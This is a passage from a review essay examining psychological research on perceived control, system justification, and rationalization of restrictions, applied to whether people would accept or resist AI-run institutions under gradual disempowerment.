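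Most of the closest later evidence is against the idea that losing control increases support for outside systems. In experiments in Spain and France by Rodríguez-López and colleagues, reminding people that they lacked control tended to reduce their support for established conservative parties, except when change looked impossible. These were not replications, because people can vote against a party and still approve of the political system. For hierarchy, Friesen reported an average effect of 0.41, but Stollberg and colleagues cite research by Lautenbacher and Fritsche as contrary evidence.

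Research from 2025 and 2026 has not filled the gap. Hoppe and colleagues studied populist reasoning, Czepluch and colleagues studied group norms, and another recent replication concerns trust between people. In *Taking Back Control*, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) studied people who are especially afraid of being exploited and proposed that giving them a sense of control would make them more trusting. Nuding, Williams and Gollwitzer (2025) tested this in two studies in *Can You Take Back Control?* and found that affirming people's control did not reduce the effect of that fear on how trustingly they behaved.

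A convincing test of whether losing control increases support for the government would have to show that people felt less in control, and compare them with people who had recalled something neutral. It would need about 110 people per group if the effect is as large as the corrected average for seeking structure, and about 440 if it is half as large. It would also need to measure separately whether people thought the system was legitimate and whether they were willing to resist it. In the 2008 study, only people who already trusted the government became more supportive, so a new sample would need enough people who distrust it to test whether losing control turns them further against it.

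## Whether the powerless defend the system more than others do

Experiments can lower people's sense of control only briefly, but surveys can reach people who have had little money or respect all their lives. Psychologists have used such surveys to test the idea that these people defend the social order more than those who benefit from it. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, named this idea the status-legitimacy hypothesis.

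The strong form of the hypothesis is that disadvantaged people see the system as more legitimate than advantaged people do. The weak form is only that some disadvantaged people see a system that harms them as legitimate. If 30% of a country's poor and 60% of its rich thought the economy was fair, the weak form would be true there and the strong form false.

The weak form would be enough for AI-run institutions to keep some support among the people who lose out to them. But for each transfer of authority to AI to make people less opposed to the next one, support would have to rise as people lose influence. The strong form comes closer to this prediction. However, it compares different people at one time, while the prediction is about the same people before and after a loss.

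### The surveys behind the strong form

In *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, Jost, Pelham and colleagues (2003) derived the strong form of the claim, that the powerless defend the system more than others do, from research on dissonance. A hotel cleaner may believe that the economy keeps her poor, but also know that she helps to keep it going by turning up for work every day and never protesting. These thoughts conflict, and she can ease the discomfort by deciding that the economy is fair. The hotel's owner has no such conflict, and so has less need to think well of the system.

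*The status-legitimacy hypothesis revisited* (Sengupta, Osborne and Sibley, 2015) summarizes the only conditions under which the effect should appear. People must not be thinking much about their own or their group's interests, must feel that they have some say in how society works, and must live in a culture that credits success to merit. The effect should also be stronger where inequality is greater.

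Jost and colleagues found some support for the strong form in national surveys of Americans. Poor people and African Americans were more willing than others to limit the right of citizens and journalists to criticize the government. Low-income Latinos trusted government officials more than high-income Latinos did, and were more likely to think the government was run for everybody's benefit. Poor people were also more likely than rich people to believe that large income differences are necessary to make people work hard, and more than 80% of the poorest group agreed. In the South, but not in the North, poor African Americans believed more strongly than wealthier ones that hard work leads to success.

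Some of these answers may not mean that people thought the system was fair. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that people who are looked down on may favour strong authority as protection against stigma, which could explain the support for limiting criticism. People who agree that hard work is rewarded may also be expressing a hope about how society should work. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) reports that people of every status endorsed such ideals more to promote an ideal system than to defend the actual one. Low-status people were also more dissatisfied with the American system than high-status people were.

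Jost has since complained that critics treat the strong form as the theory's general prediction. The confusion is understandable, because the 2003 paper presents the dissonance argument as the strongest form of the theory's hypothesis.

### Tests in more countries

Brandt tested the strong form of the hypothesis on 151,794 people, using two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. The measures of status included income, education, race and self-reported social class. The measures of legitimacy were trust in the government and confidence in other institutions. On average, advantaged people either saw the system as more legitimate than disadvantaged people did or barely differed from them. Inequality and civil liberties did not explain when the hypothesis would hold.

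Individual results varied widely around these averages. Sengupta and colleagues point out that many of Brandt's analyses favoured the hypothesis, and they think it holds in circumstances that Brandt did not measure. But with so many surveys and measures of status, some comparisons would favour the hypothesis by chance.

Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, with the top rung for people with the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs. They also answered four sets of questions about legitimacy, such as whether society is fair and whether they trust the government. People on the top rung rated the system as more legitimate than people on the bottom rung did, by 15% of the scale. That is less than 2%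 per rung, but the estimated difference was in the same direction in all 30 countries.

Brandt and colleagues then looked for conditions that would reverse this pattern, such as low self-esteem or a meritocratic culture, and found none. In countries with more civil liberties, where disadvantaged people should defend the system most according to the dissonance argument, high-status people defended it more than low-status people by an even wider margin. The study could have missed small differences between countries, however. Most of its participants were university students, and only 34% placed themselves in the lower half of the ladder, so it provides little evidence about people in severe poverty.

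One large study partly supports the strong form. Buchel, Luijkx and Achterberg (2021), in *Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status as Sources of Status-Legitimacy Effect*, analysed surveys of more than 46,000 people in 28 countries from 1992, 1999 and 2009. Overall, people with higher incomes and people who placed themselves higher on an income ladder accepted larger pay gaps. But in the most unequal countries, poorer people were more likely than richer people to say that large income differences were necessary for their country's prosperity, and less likely to say that the differences were too large.

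This reversal is small, and it appears for income but not for where people think they stand in society. The Gini index measures income inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. In a country that scores 0.1 above average, Buchel and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling a household's income lowers agreement that income differences are necessary by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same country, people who place themselves at the top of the social ladder still agree about 0.1 more than people who place themselves at the bottom.

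*Exploring system justification phenomenon among disadvantaged individuals* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2023) describes two representative surveys in Hungary, from 2010 and 2018, in which people of higher socioeconomic status supported the system more than those of lower status. Low-status Hungarians supported it more strongly if they were committed to the ideology of those in power, so some of them may simply have liked what the government stood for.

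### Supporting one part of a system and rejecting another

Sengupta and colleagues think earlier studies had conflicting results partly because they measured different things. If an Asian New Zealander experiences unfairness because of her ethnicity, the dissonance concerns relations between ethnic groups. She can resolve it by deciding that those relations are fair, without changing her mind about parliament.

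In a test of this idea, 6,162 New Zealanders rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements were "In general, the New Zealand political system operates as it should" and "In general, relations between different ethnic groups in New Zealand are fair". The table gives the average ratings.

| | European | Asian | Pacific | Māori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The political system operates as it should | 4.27 | 4.29 | 4.18 | 3.73 |
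| Relations between ethnic groups are fair | 4.21 | 4.65 | 4.73 | 4.16 |

Asian and Pacific people, who are worse off than Europeans on average, rated ethnic relations as fairer than Europeans did, which fits the strong form. But they rated the political system about as highly as Europeans did, which does not fit it. The conclusion therefore depends on which question a researcher asks.

On average, Māori doubted that the political system works properly, rating it below the midpoint of the scale and lower than any other group did. They rated the fairness of ethnic relations slightly above the midpoint. Sengupta and colleagues had expected Māori to be more critical than Europeans on both questions, because political struggle is an important part of Māori identity, but the two groups hardly differed on ethnic relations.

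Dissonance is only one possible explanation. Most of the Asian respondents and about half of the Pacific ones were born abroad, and may have been comparing New Zealand with somewhere worse. The pattern remained after Sengupta and colleagues adjusted for country of birth, but people born in New Zealand can also make such comparisons through their parents. Europeans who disagreed that ethnic relations were fair may have meant that the country was unfair to minorities or to Europeans, and a single question cannot show which they meant.

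Buchel and colleagues' results also count against the idea that people defend the particular hierarchy that holds them back. In unequal countries, poorer people were relatively accepting of high pay for government ministers, but not for company bosses. If they were defending the hierarchy that keeps them poor, they should have been at least as accepting of the bosses' pay.

Studies also define disadvantage differently. An immigrant surgeon from a low-status ethnic group may earn more than most people, so she would count as disadvantaged in a study of ethnicity and advantaged in a study of income. If she defends the system, she would be evidence in the first study that disadvantaged people defend it more than others do, and evidence against that claim in the second.

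### Hope, national identity and the lack of alternatives

Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears accept that some disadvantaged people support the system, but doubt that they do so from a separate motive to justify it. Their social identity model of system attitudes assumes that people want to think well of their groups and to see their groups' position accurately. Caricati and Owuamalam (2020), in *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged*, describe three ways these ordinary wishes could lead people to support a system that disadvantages them.

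A market trader from a poor ethnic minority may have several reasons for saying that her country's system is fair. She may hope that her group will rise within it, because more of its children now go to university. Or she may think of herself mainly as a citizen and praise the system as a way of praising her nation. She may also see no realistic alternative. If everybody around her treats a richer group's position as legitimate and permanent, she may just be acknowledging where her group stands.

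There is some evidence that hope and national identity lead people to justify the system. Caricati and Owuamalam cite studies in which people who hoped that their group would advance justified the system more, and one in which members of a religious minority justified it more when they emphasized an identity they shared with the majority. Caricati and colleagues describe a survey of 40 countries in which people who identified more strongly with their nation trusted its institutions more, even after the researchers adjusted for national wealth and inequality. Brandt and colleagues found that low-status people who believed it was possible to move up in society saw the system as much more legitimate. But people who already think a system is fair may also be more hopeful about it and prouder of their country.

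People can also find a system acceptable because somebody else is worse off. Caricati and Owuamalam describe a study in which nurses were more likely to justify the healthcare hierarchy when they could compare themselves with healthcare assistants, who rank below them. The nurses may have been protecting the advantages they had, even though doctors had more.

The evidence that people support a system because they see no alternative is more mixed. In Brandt and colleagues' study, low-status people who thought the hierarchy would last saw the system as less legitimate. This finding is also a problem for system justification theory, whose supporters expect people to defend systems they cannot escape. Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears could answer that their explanation applies only when people see the hierarchy as both lasting and legitimate.

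### The reply from system justification theory

Jost accepts that hope could be one reason why poor people support the system, but doubts that it explains much. In *Ideology and the Limits of Self-Interest*, Jost, Langer and colleagues studied a representative sample of low-income Americans. Only 24% agreed that they might one day become rich, while 47% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Those who agreed did not justify the system more than the others. However, a cleaner can expect her children or her ethnic group to do better without expecting to become rich herself, so this finding does not count against much of the social identity explanation.

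Jost also rejects the idea that disadvantaged people are just acknowledging reality. Rubin and a colleague had compared them to a football team that admits it has lost. Jost replies that a team admits defeat only if it accepts the rules and the referee, and otherwise complains that somebody cheated. On this view, poor people who accept that they have lost are already treating the contest as fair, and a theory of legitimacy has to explain why.

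National identity doesn't explain every case either. Jost cites the psychologist Robbie Sutton's point that some systems are not groups people can identify with. A university ranking, for example, affects students and lecturers, but they are not members of it. A claimant likewise cannot belong to a benefits algorithm, though she might support it out of national pride if she saw it as one of her country's achievements.

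Jost, Bertin and colleagues (2023) also object that the social identity model treats support for injustice as a neutral process, and that several of its explanations assume people already see the status quo as legitimate. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) reply in *Social identity explanations of system justification* that their model does take ideology into account, and that both theories begin with existing arrangements. They consider their explanation simpler because it needs two motives, both concerned with groups, while system justification theory has motives at three levels. They note that Jost and colleagues now concede that group motives explain some cases, and they think the challenge is to find cases that a separate motive explains better.

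Researchers could look for such cases among disadvantaged people to whom the social identity explanations do not apply, because they expect no progress for their group, feel little attachment to the nation, and see the hierarchy as neither legitimate nor permanent. A game lasting several weeks, with rules that favour one team, could create these conditions. Researchers could then make some members of the losing team depend on the game for most of their earnings, and check that this did not make them more hopeful or more attached to the players as a whole.

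If the dependent players came to see the rules as fairer, even when they answered anonymously, a separate motive to defend the system would be the better explanation. If only hope or a shared identity had this effect, the social identity model would explain it better. A single study that found no effect of dependence would not rule out a separate motive, because the players might not care enough about a game to need to defend it.

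### Low status and low perceived control

Even a clear answer about status would not show what happens when people lose control. Brandt and colleagues define status as prestige and respect, which people can have without much power or perceived control. A retired judge in a nursing home, for example, may have high status but little say over when she eats or sleeps. People with low status can also feel in control, as a self-employed window cleaner might if he believes his income depends entirely on how hard he works.

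The surveys mostly cannot separate these cases. Buchel and colleagues acknowledge that neither income nor perceived rank is an ideal measure of powerlessness, and recommend asking people whether they feel able to reach their goals. Brandt and colleagues measured how powerful people felt and adjusted for it. Their main result therefore compares people of different status who feel equally powerful, so it cannot show how feeling powerless affects support for the system.

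The dissonance argument gives a reason to expect low status and low control to have different effects. It assumes that people feel they have some say in the system, because otherwise they would not feel responsible for keeping it going. A poor woman who votes and thinks her vote counts has her own part in the system to rationalize. If she comes to believe that nothing she does makes a difference, she loses that reason to defend the system, but compensatory control theory predicts that she will support it more.

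Evidence about low status therefore cannot substitute for evidence about low perceived control, or the reverse. The surveys are strong evidence against the strong form of the status-legitimacy hypothesis, but only weak evidence against the claim that losing control increases support for the system. Poor people often feel less in control, so a large effect of low control would probably have shown up to some extent in the surveys, unless another effect of poverty, such as anger at unfair treatment, cancelled it out.

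For AI, the difference between status and control matters most if gradual disempowerment takes the milder form in which people stay prosperous. A surgeon and a hospital cleaner could both lose influence while the surgeon remained richer and more respected. Comparing their opinions of the system would not show whether either had come to support it more after losing influence.

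## When people accept a restriction and when they fight it

In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people's response to a restriction depends on whether it looks final. If it does, people rationalize it, meaning that they come to like it, or to mind it less, because they expect to be stuck with it. If they see a way out, they respond with reactance, meaning that they fight it.

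Kristin Laurin gives a practical reason for this in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. People gain nothing by resenting a rule they can't change, so they may as well come to terms with it, but if they might still defeat the rule, anger is useful because it motivates them to fight. Her explanation goes further than Wortman and Brehm's model, in which people can give up without changing their minds.

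Laurin and colleagues call a restriction absolute if it is complete, certain and permanent, like a law that definitively bans all older people from driving. A restriction is nonabsolute if it exempts some people, still needs approval, is hard to enforce or might be repealed. They point out that earlier researchers had mostly studied rationalization and reactance in different situations. Experiments on rationalization usually concern things that have already happened or are certain to happen. In a classic reactance experiment, by contrast, people could not choose a particular record as a gift, but they could still buy it.

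### Laws that will pass and laws that might not

In the first of two experiments, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A comparison group read only this. The others also read that their government had decided to lower the limits. Some of them read that the law would definitely take effect, and some that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

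Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the comparison group did. Those who thought officials might still reject the law viewed lower limits less favourably, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Both effects appeared among students who drove often (standardized coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40) but not among those who rarely drove.

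Another possible explanation for this result is that a law certain to pass may sound like a good one because nobody seems to oppose it, while a law that officials might reject sounds questionable. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues had 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a mobile phone while driving. Most also read about a government plan to ban it. Half the participants read about the United States and half about India. If people were judging the law only by its chance of passing, the country should not have mattered.

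Americans who read that a ban on using a phone while driving was certain in their own country said that doing so was less important to them than did those who read that the ban was certain in India. When the ban might still fail, those who read about their own country said it was more important to them than did those who read about India. The results were about the same whether the ban's chance of failing was "quite small" or reasonable, so even a small chance that a restriction will fail may be enough to cause reactance.

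The experiment had eight versions with only about 32 people in each, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The published statistics also look odd. Laurin and colleagues list three degrees of freedom for comparisons of two groups, which normally have one, and this number affects how easily a result counts as significant. If that is the only mistake, the comparisons between the United States and India remain significant after correcting it. But Americans for whom the ban was certain (p of about 0.06) or very likely (p of about 0.10) no longer differ reliably from Americans who read about no ban.

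The second experiment also measured only how people felt about phoning while driving, which is narrower than support for the law. Someone can decide they never much liked phoning from the car and still think badly of the government that banned it. The speed limit experiment came closer to measuring endorsement because it measured support for the policy, but neither experiment measured what people thought of the government.

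### Coming to like what seems likely

People may start to rationalize a change before it is certain. For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 presidential election. Each survey began with a supposed expert forecast, which ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore (51% to 43%) to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin.

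Republicans found a Gore presidency more desirable, and a Bush presidency less desirable, the more likely a Gore victory seemed. Democrats also thought less of Gore when he seemed likely to lose. They thought better of Bush when he seemed likely to win, but that change could be due to chance. Independents and undecided voters showed no reliable change. Kay and colleagues call devaluing something out of reach "sour grapes" and finding merit in something unwelcome "sweet lemons".

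Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees over the next three years. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students saw a large increase as less bad when it was more likely, and a large decrease as less attractive when it was less likely. When the change was small, its likelihood made no difference. A wish to feel better may not explain these results, because the forecast referred to Stanford's economic situation, and a high chance of a large increase may have suggested that the university badly needed the money.

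These results are hard to reconcile with the 2012 results. A tuition increase with an 80% chance is not certain, so students should have resented it, as Americans seemed to resent a phone ban that would very probably pass. Kay and colleagues did not include a group that received no forecast, so perhaps students did resent the increase at every level of likelihood. But it is unclear why they resented it less as it became more likely, since Laurin and colleagues found almost no difference between a ban that was very likely and one that was only somewhat likely.

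One possible explanation is that people fight a change only when they can picture how it could be stopped. The phone ban depended on a vote, so people could picture officials voting no. Students could not tell from a board of trustees' percentage estimate whom to argue with. Neither paper tests this idea, but it implies that people might accept a change described as "80% likely" and fight the same change if told it "still has to pass a vote."

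### The days before and after a change

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after three real changes took effect. People already expected these changes, so their attitudes had little reason to shift on the day itself unless people respond to a change becoming real.

In 2014, San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban and 50 the following week. Those surveyed afterwards thought the ban less inconvenient and less of an infringement on people's rights than those surveyed before. But the two surveys reached different people, and samples this small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

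In the next study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin surveyed 248 Ontario smokers twice, around the time the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers who took the second survey after the ban began reported having done less of their smoking in those places than they had said the first time. Those who took it before the ban gave about the same answers both times. Laurin suggests that the smokers played down what they had lost. Alternatively, people who had just stopped smoking on patios may have remembered their old habits as closer to their new ones.

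The third study is the strongest because Laurin registered the analysis plan in advance and followed the same people throughout. A nationally representative sample of 621 Americans gave their opinions of Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, in January 2017 a week before the inauguration, and again shortly after it. Their opinions were more favourable after the inauguration, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony. The presidency also felt more real to people afterwards, which seemed to explain the change.

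In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin concludes that polls about a proposed policy will overestimate opposition to it once it takes effect. Whether that's true depends on how long the effect lasts, and these studies cover only the first days. A smoker might accept a patio ban in January and resent it in July. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* mentions that Americans' support for abortion rights grew in the year after the Supreme Court established them in 1973, while the court's legalization of same-sex marriage shifted opinion less. But people had other reasons to change their minds on both subjects.

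The size of the effect matters too. Among people who thought badly of Trump's presidency, the improvement in their opinion could be slight. A Democrat whose opinion of the president rises from terrible to very bad still opposes him and might still join a protest march.

### From one restriction to a whole country

Lost control can make people support a political order only if they come to justify more than the rule that restricts them. Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010) tested this in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* by making people feel unable to leave their country. In one of three experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, 28 Canadian women read that moving abroad would become either harder or easier. They then read that Canadian men's starting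 salaries were 20% higher than women's. Women who expected leaving to become harder were less inclined to blame the pay gap on a problem with the Canadian system, although the gap had nothing to do with emigration.

Laurin's master's thesis, *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (2008), reports what appears to be the same experiment. Women who expected leaving Canada to be hard agreed more that "genuine differences between men and women" explained the gap than women who expected it to be easy (5.23 compared with 3.07 on a nine-point scale). That is a standardized difference of about 1.0, but with about 14 women per group, a difference smaller than about 0.8 could not have reached significance, so the true effect is probably smaller than the one reported. The experiment also had no group that read something neutral about emigration, so feeling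 trapped may have had no effect, and the women who expected leaving to be easy may instead have become more critical of Canada.

The thesis also suggests a limit on how far justification spreads. Twenty-six men read the same texts, and those who read that leaving would be harder believed it but explained the pay gap no differently from the others. Laurin reasons that people are motivated to justify an injustice only if they could suffer from it themselves. In another experiment, with 62 women, those who read that Germany was hard to leave were no more inclined to excuse a German pay gap. So people who feel trapped may defend the parts of a system that could hurt them without defending all of it.

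Laurin tested a more practical kind of support on 35 Canadians, who rated programmes such as soup kitchens and job training for unemployed people. Those who had read that leaving Canada would become harder were less willing to support the programmes, averaging 5.35 on a seven-point scale against 6.00 for the others. Laurin counts this as defending the status quo, because supporting such a programme means admitting that something needs fixing. But even that group averaged well above the middle of the scale, so most of them presumably still wanted to fix it.

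Laurin and colleagues suggest that people in the Middle East rationalized their dictatorships while the regimes seemed permanent, and became angry in 2011 once they saw that a similar regime could fall. However, people under a dictatorship also have good reason to hide what they think. Many may have hated the regime all along and acquiesced without endorsing it until they had a chance to speak out.

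The Soviet government refused exit visas to Jewish citizens, and many of them formed dissident groups that attacked the entire system. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit* suggests that Soviet repression may have been too dreadful to justify. Laurin and colleagues likewise expect some restrictions, such as a law putting the state in charge of arranging all marriages, to be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize.

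A supporter of the theory could also say that the Soviet dissidents never saw the refusals as final, and they may not have, since an applicant can hope to succeed next time. But if researchers decide only afterwards whether people thought a restriction was final, the theory can explain any outcome. To test the theory, they would need to ask people beforehand how likely the restriction is to end, and then see who comes to accept it.

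All of these experiments involve Laurin, Kay or both, so independent evidence is especially valuable. The little discussed so far is mixed. The Spanish voters supported the governing party more when change looked impossible, which fits the theory. But in the 30-country survey, low-status people who expected the hierarchy to last saw the system as less legitimate, which does not fit. The survey is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because people who think a system is rigged may expect it to last for that reason.

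### Change in small steps

Gradual disempowerment would take people's influence away in small steps rather than through a single law. Suppose a city's housing office buys software to sort applications. The next year the software starts recommending decisions. A year later, clerks need a manager's permission to overrule it, and after that the council stops replacing clerks who leave, though at every stage it could still go back.

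People seem to react only to changes that matter to them. The students who rarely drove did not care about speed limits, and the Stanford students did not rationalize small changes in tuition. So although each step should cause reactance because it is reversible, a family waiting for a flat may neither resent nor rationalize a minor software update.

In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) propose that acceptance also depends on whether people are thinking about the restriction. Their participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. So people might go along with a reversible change simply because they are busy.

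By the time applicants realize that software runs the housing office, the last clerk who knew how to assess an application may have retired. The arrangement could then look final, even though no single step did, and the theory predicts that people would start to rationalize it. But changing the office in steps also gives opponents several chances to object. If a local newspaper described all four changes in one article while some clerks still worked there, readers would see one large change that the council could still reverse. Reactance should be strongest under those conditions.

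This is an inference, because each experiment tested a single change rather than a series. Laurin and colleagues also suspect that how final a restriction seems matters more than how final it is. If so, two applicants at the same office might respond in opposite ways because only one has heard that the council will review the software in the spring.

### Believing that AI control is inevitable

Many people may already think of AI as something they cannot stop. Academics who organized a conference at the University of Birmingham describe in Transforming Society a widespread sense that AI is "going to happen to us, like it or not", which they think makes it harder to organize against AI's harms. An ethicist writing in Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* rejects the idea as technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people have started working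 on it. For the psychology, whether the public believes AI is unstoppable matters more than whether it is.

Suppose an algorithm is due to take over decisions about a woman's disability benefit. If she is sure the change will happen and won't be reversed, the theory predicts that she will mind losing the human assessor less and find more to like in the algorithm, such as its consistency. If she hears that parliament could still block the plan, the theory predicts that she will value the human assessor more than before and be keener to fight, even if the plan will probably go ahead. Her neighbour, who has never claimed a benefit, is unlikely to react much in either case.

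The dispute over home care in Australia fits this pattern. After the Ombudsman's criticism and the Senate's bill, claimants had reason to think the rule against overriding the algorithm could change. But those who had lost physiotherapy had good reason to fight whatever their chances, so the case does not show that hope of change led them to fight.

Telling people that AI control is inevitable might also not persuade them. If the claim comes from a company that sells AI, people may see it as an attempt to influence them, which tends to provoke reactance. The claim is also vague, so even people who believe it may not accept a particular AI-run system. A nurse may be certain that AI will spread through the economy and still think her union can keep it from setting her hospital's staffing levels.

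No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured or varied whether people think AI control is inevitable, so these predictions are inferences from research on speed limits, tuition fees and emigration. One survey experiment concerns irreversible delegation to AI, but delegation can be irreversible without being inevitable.

An experiment by political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), comes fairly close to testing whether people rationalize AI control that they think is certain. Participants read forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made them slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. People cannot tell from an arrival date whether anybody could stop AI, so the experiment cannot show how they would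 respond if they thought AI control was certain.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied why AI has not become a strongly polarizing political issue by surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about what they know about AI and how they expect it to affect the economy. People may be quiet partly because they think AI is inevitable and see little point in arguing about it. But people who don't yet expect AI to affect them would be just as quiet, and they might start to object once it did.

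## Whether people with little control accept AI as a substitute

People who have lost control and think AI is here to stay might come to rely on it rather than just tolerate it. They might do so if an AI system seemed powerful, orderly and on their side, much as others rely on gods and governments. But if AI is what lowered their sense of control, they would have to find comfort in the cause of that loss. Researchers have mostly studied separately whether AI makes people feel less in control and whether people who feel less in control are more willing to accept AI.

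### Whether AI lowers perceived control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read descriptions of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail. The researchers randomly assigned them one of five versions of each description. In one version, human officials did the work, with delays, mistakes or inconsistent decisions. In another, AI made the process faster and more consistent.

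The other three versions began with the same praise for AI, and each then added a different problem. In one, the state had come to depend on the AI and lost the skills to do without it. In another, people could hardly challenge the AI's decisions, and in the third, nobody knew how the AI made its decisions. After each description, participants rated how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that control was being lost. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

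| | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| Efficient AI | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Efficient AI the state cannot do without | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Efficient AI that people can hardly challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Efficient AI that nobody understands | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about efficient AI raised trust in the government by half a point, as Wuttke and colleagues had predicted. It also made people feel less in control, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, an effect the researchers had made no prediction about. Reading about the three flawed systems lowered perceived control much further and reduced trust below its level for human officials. Of the people who read about human officials, 45% scored above the midpoint on loss of control, compared with 82% of those who read that the state could no longer do without the AI.

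The results can be reconciled with compensatory control theory, but they aren't evidence for it. With the efficient system, people felt less in control and trusted the government more, as the theory predicts, but they may simply trust a government that pays tax refunds sooner. With the flawed systems, their sense of control fell further, and their trust fell too. A supporter of the theory could answer that these systems looked neither orderly nor friendly, so people wouldn't be expected to rely on them.

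The questions about control were also narrow. One was whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", which is about the country. The other was whether "anonymous forces" beyond the participant's control make decisions that affect her life. A woman who has just read that a machine checks her tax return may agree because of what she read, and might still feel in charge of her job, friendships and health. The experiment therefore shows that AI in government can make people feel they have less say over government, but whether it also weakens their general belief that their own actions matter is less certain.

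Some of the wording may also have affected the results. In the description of tax decisions that people can hardly challenge, the researchers call the system "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which would put most readers off. The effects on trust were weaker for welfare than for tax and bail. When the researchers analysed the welfare descriptions alone, the drop in trust could have been due to chance for two of the three flawed systems.

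### Why people did not come to terms with an irreversible system

Laurin and colleagues' research suggests that people mind a restriction less once it looks final. But in the British experiment, people who read that the state could hardly go back to human decisions trusted the government less and felt less in control. Across the three flawed systems, 66% to 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

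One possible reason is that participants only imagined being stuck with these systems and knew that the real tax office still employed human inspectors. A story about an irreversible system would then have been a warning about something the country could still prevent, which should cause reactance.

The descriptions also presented the AI systems as both irreversible and faulty. In the tax version, the AI had made systematic errors, and no one still working at the tax office knew enough to find the cause. Few people would come to accept such a system. All three flawed systems had similar effects, so participants may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general. A fairer test would describe an AI system that works well and vary only whether the government could withdraw it.

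Wuttke and colleagues expect opinion to turn against AI over time, which they call "failure by success". Early gains in efficiency win people over, so governments use AI more widely, and then the public notices that it has become hard to understand, challenge or remove. Research on rationalization suggests the reverse, that opposition is strongest before a system arrives and weakens once people live under it. Both could be right at different times, since people might accept a new system within days and turn against it years later, when it wrongly turns down someone they know. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people from before a real system took over until long afterward.

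### Robots and the wish for a human hierarchy

Unlike the British researchers, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who feel less in control want more order of some other kind. *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* reports their three experiments with 1,128 people in China. In the first, 270 people read an article headed either "Robots: Replacing Human Labor?" or "Robots: Just a Fad?" (Dolan, 2026, *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*). Those who read that robots might take over human jobs felt less in control, and people who felt less in control more strongly preferred strict social hierarchies.

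In the second experiment, 400 people read one of the same articles and then wrote about either a time when they had a lot of control or an everyday routine. The threatening article strengthened the preference for hierarchy only among those who wrote about a routine. This is better evidence that control matters, although remembering a time when they had control may also have cheered people up or made them feel more employable.

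The third experiment used videos instead of articles. Some of the 458 participants watched robots move boxes, open doors and hold conversations, while others watched robots struggle with such tasks. Each participant then read an essay about a society whose laws either were or were not well prepared for AI. Watching capable robots increased the preference for workplace hierarchy only among people who had read about the unprepared society.

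Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that an orderly society already gives people the structure they would otherwise seek in hierarchy. But the essay about good laws may simply have made robots seem less dangerous, so that people no longer felt a threat they needed to compensate for.

These recent results support compensatory control theory after several failed replications, and they concern a threat that many workers take seriously. But they provide little evidence about support for AI-run systems, because the hierarchies that people preferred were human ones. A warehouse worker who has watched a robot do her job may want a manager with clear authority. She might follow the robot's schedule if that manager told her to, or she might expect the manager to keep robots out of the warehouse. A stronger wish for hierarchy could therefore lead people to accept AI or to resist it.

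Feng Yu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the findings show the need for "a stable and reliable system of robot governance". On this view too, the order that reassures people comes from human laws that restrain the machines. Yu cautioned that the participants may not have distinguished robots from AI in general, and that all of them came from China, where people are relatively accepting of unequal hierarchies.

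### Whether people who feel less in control are more comfortable with AI

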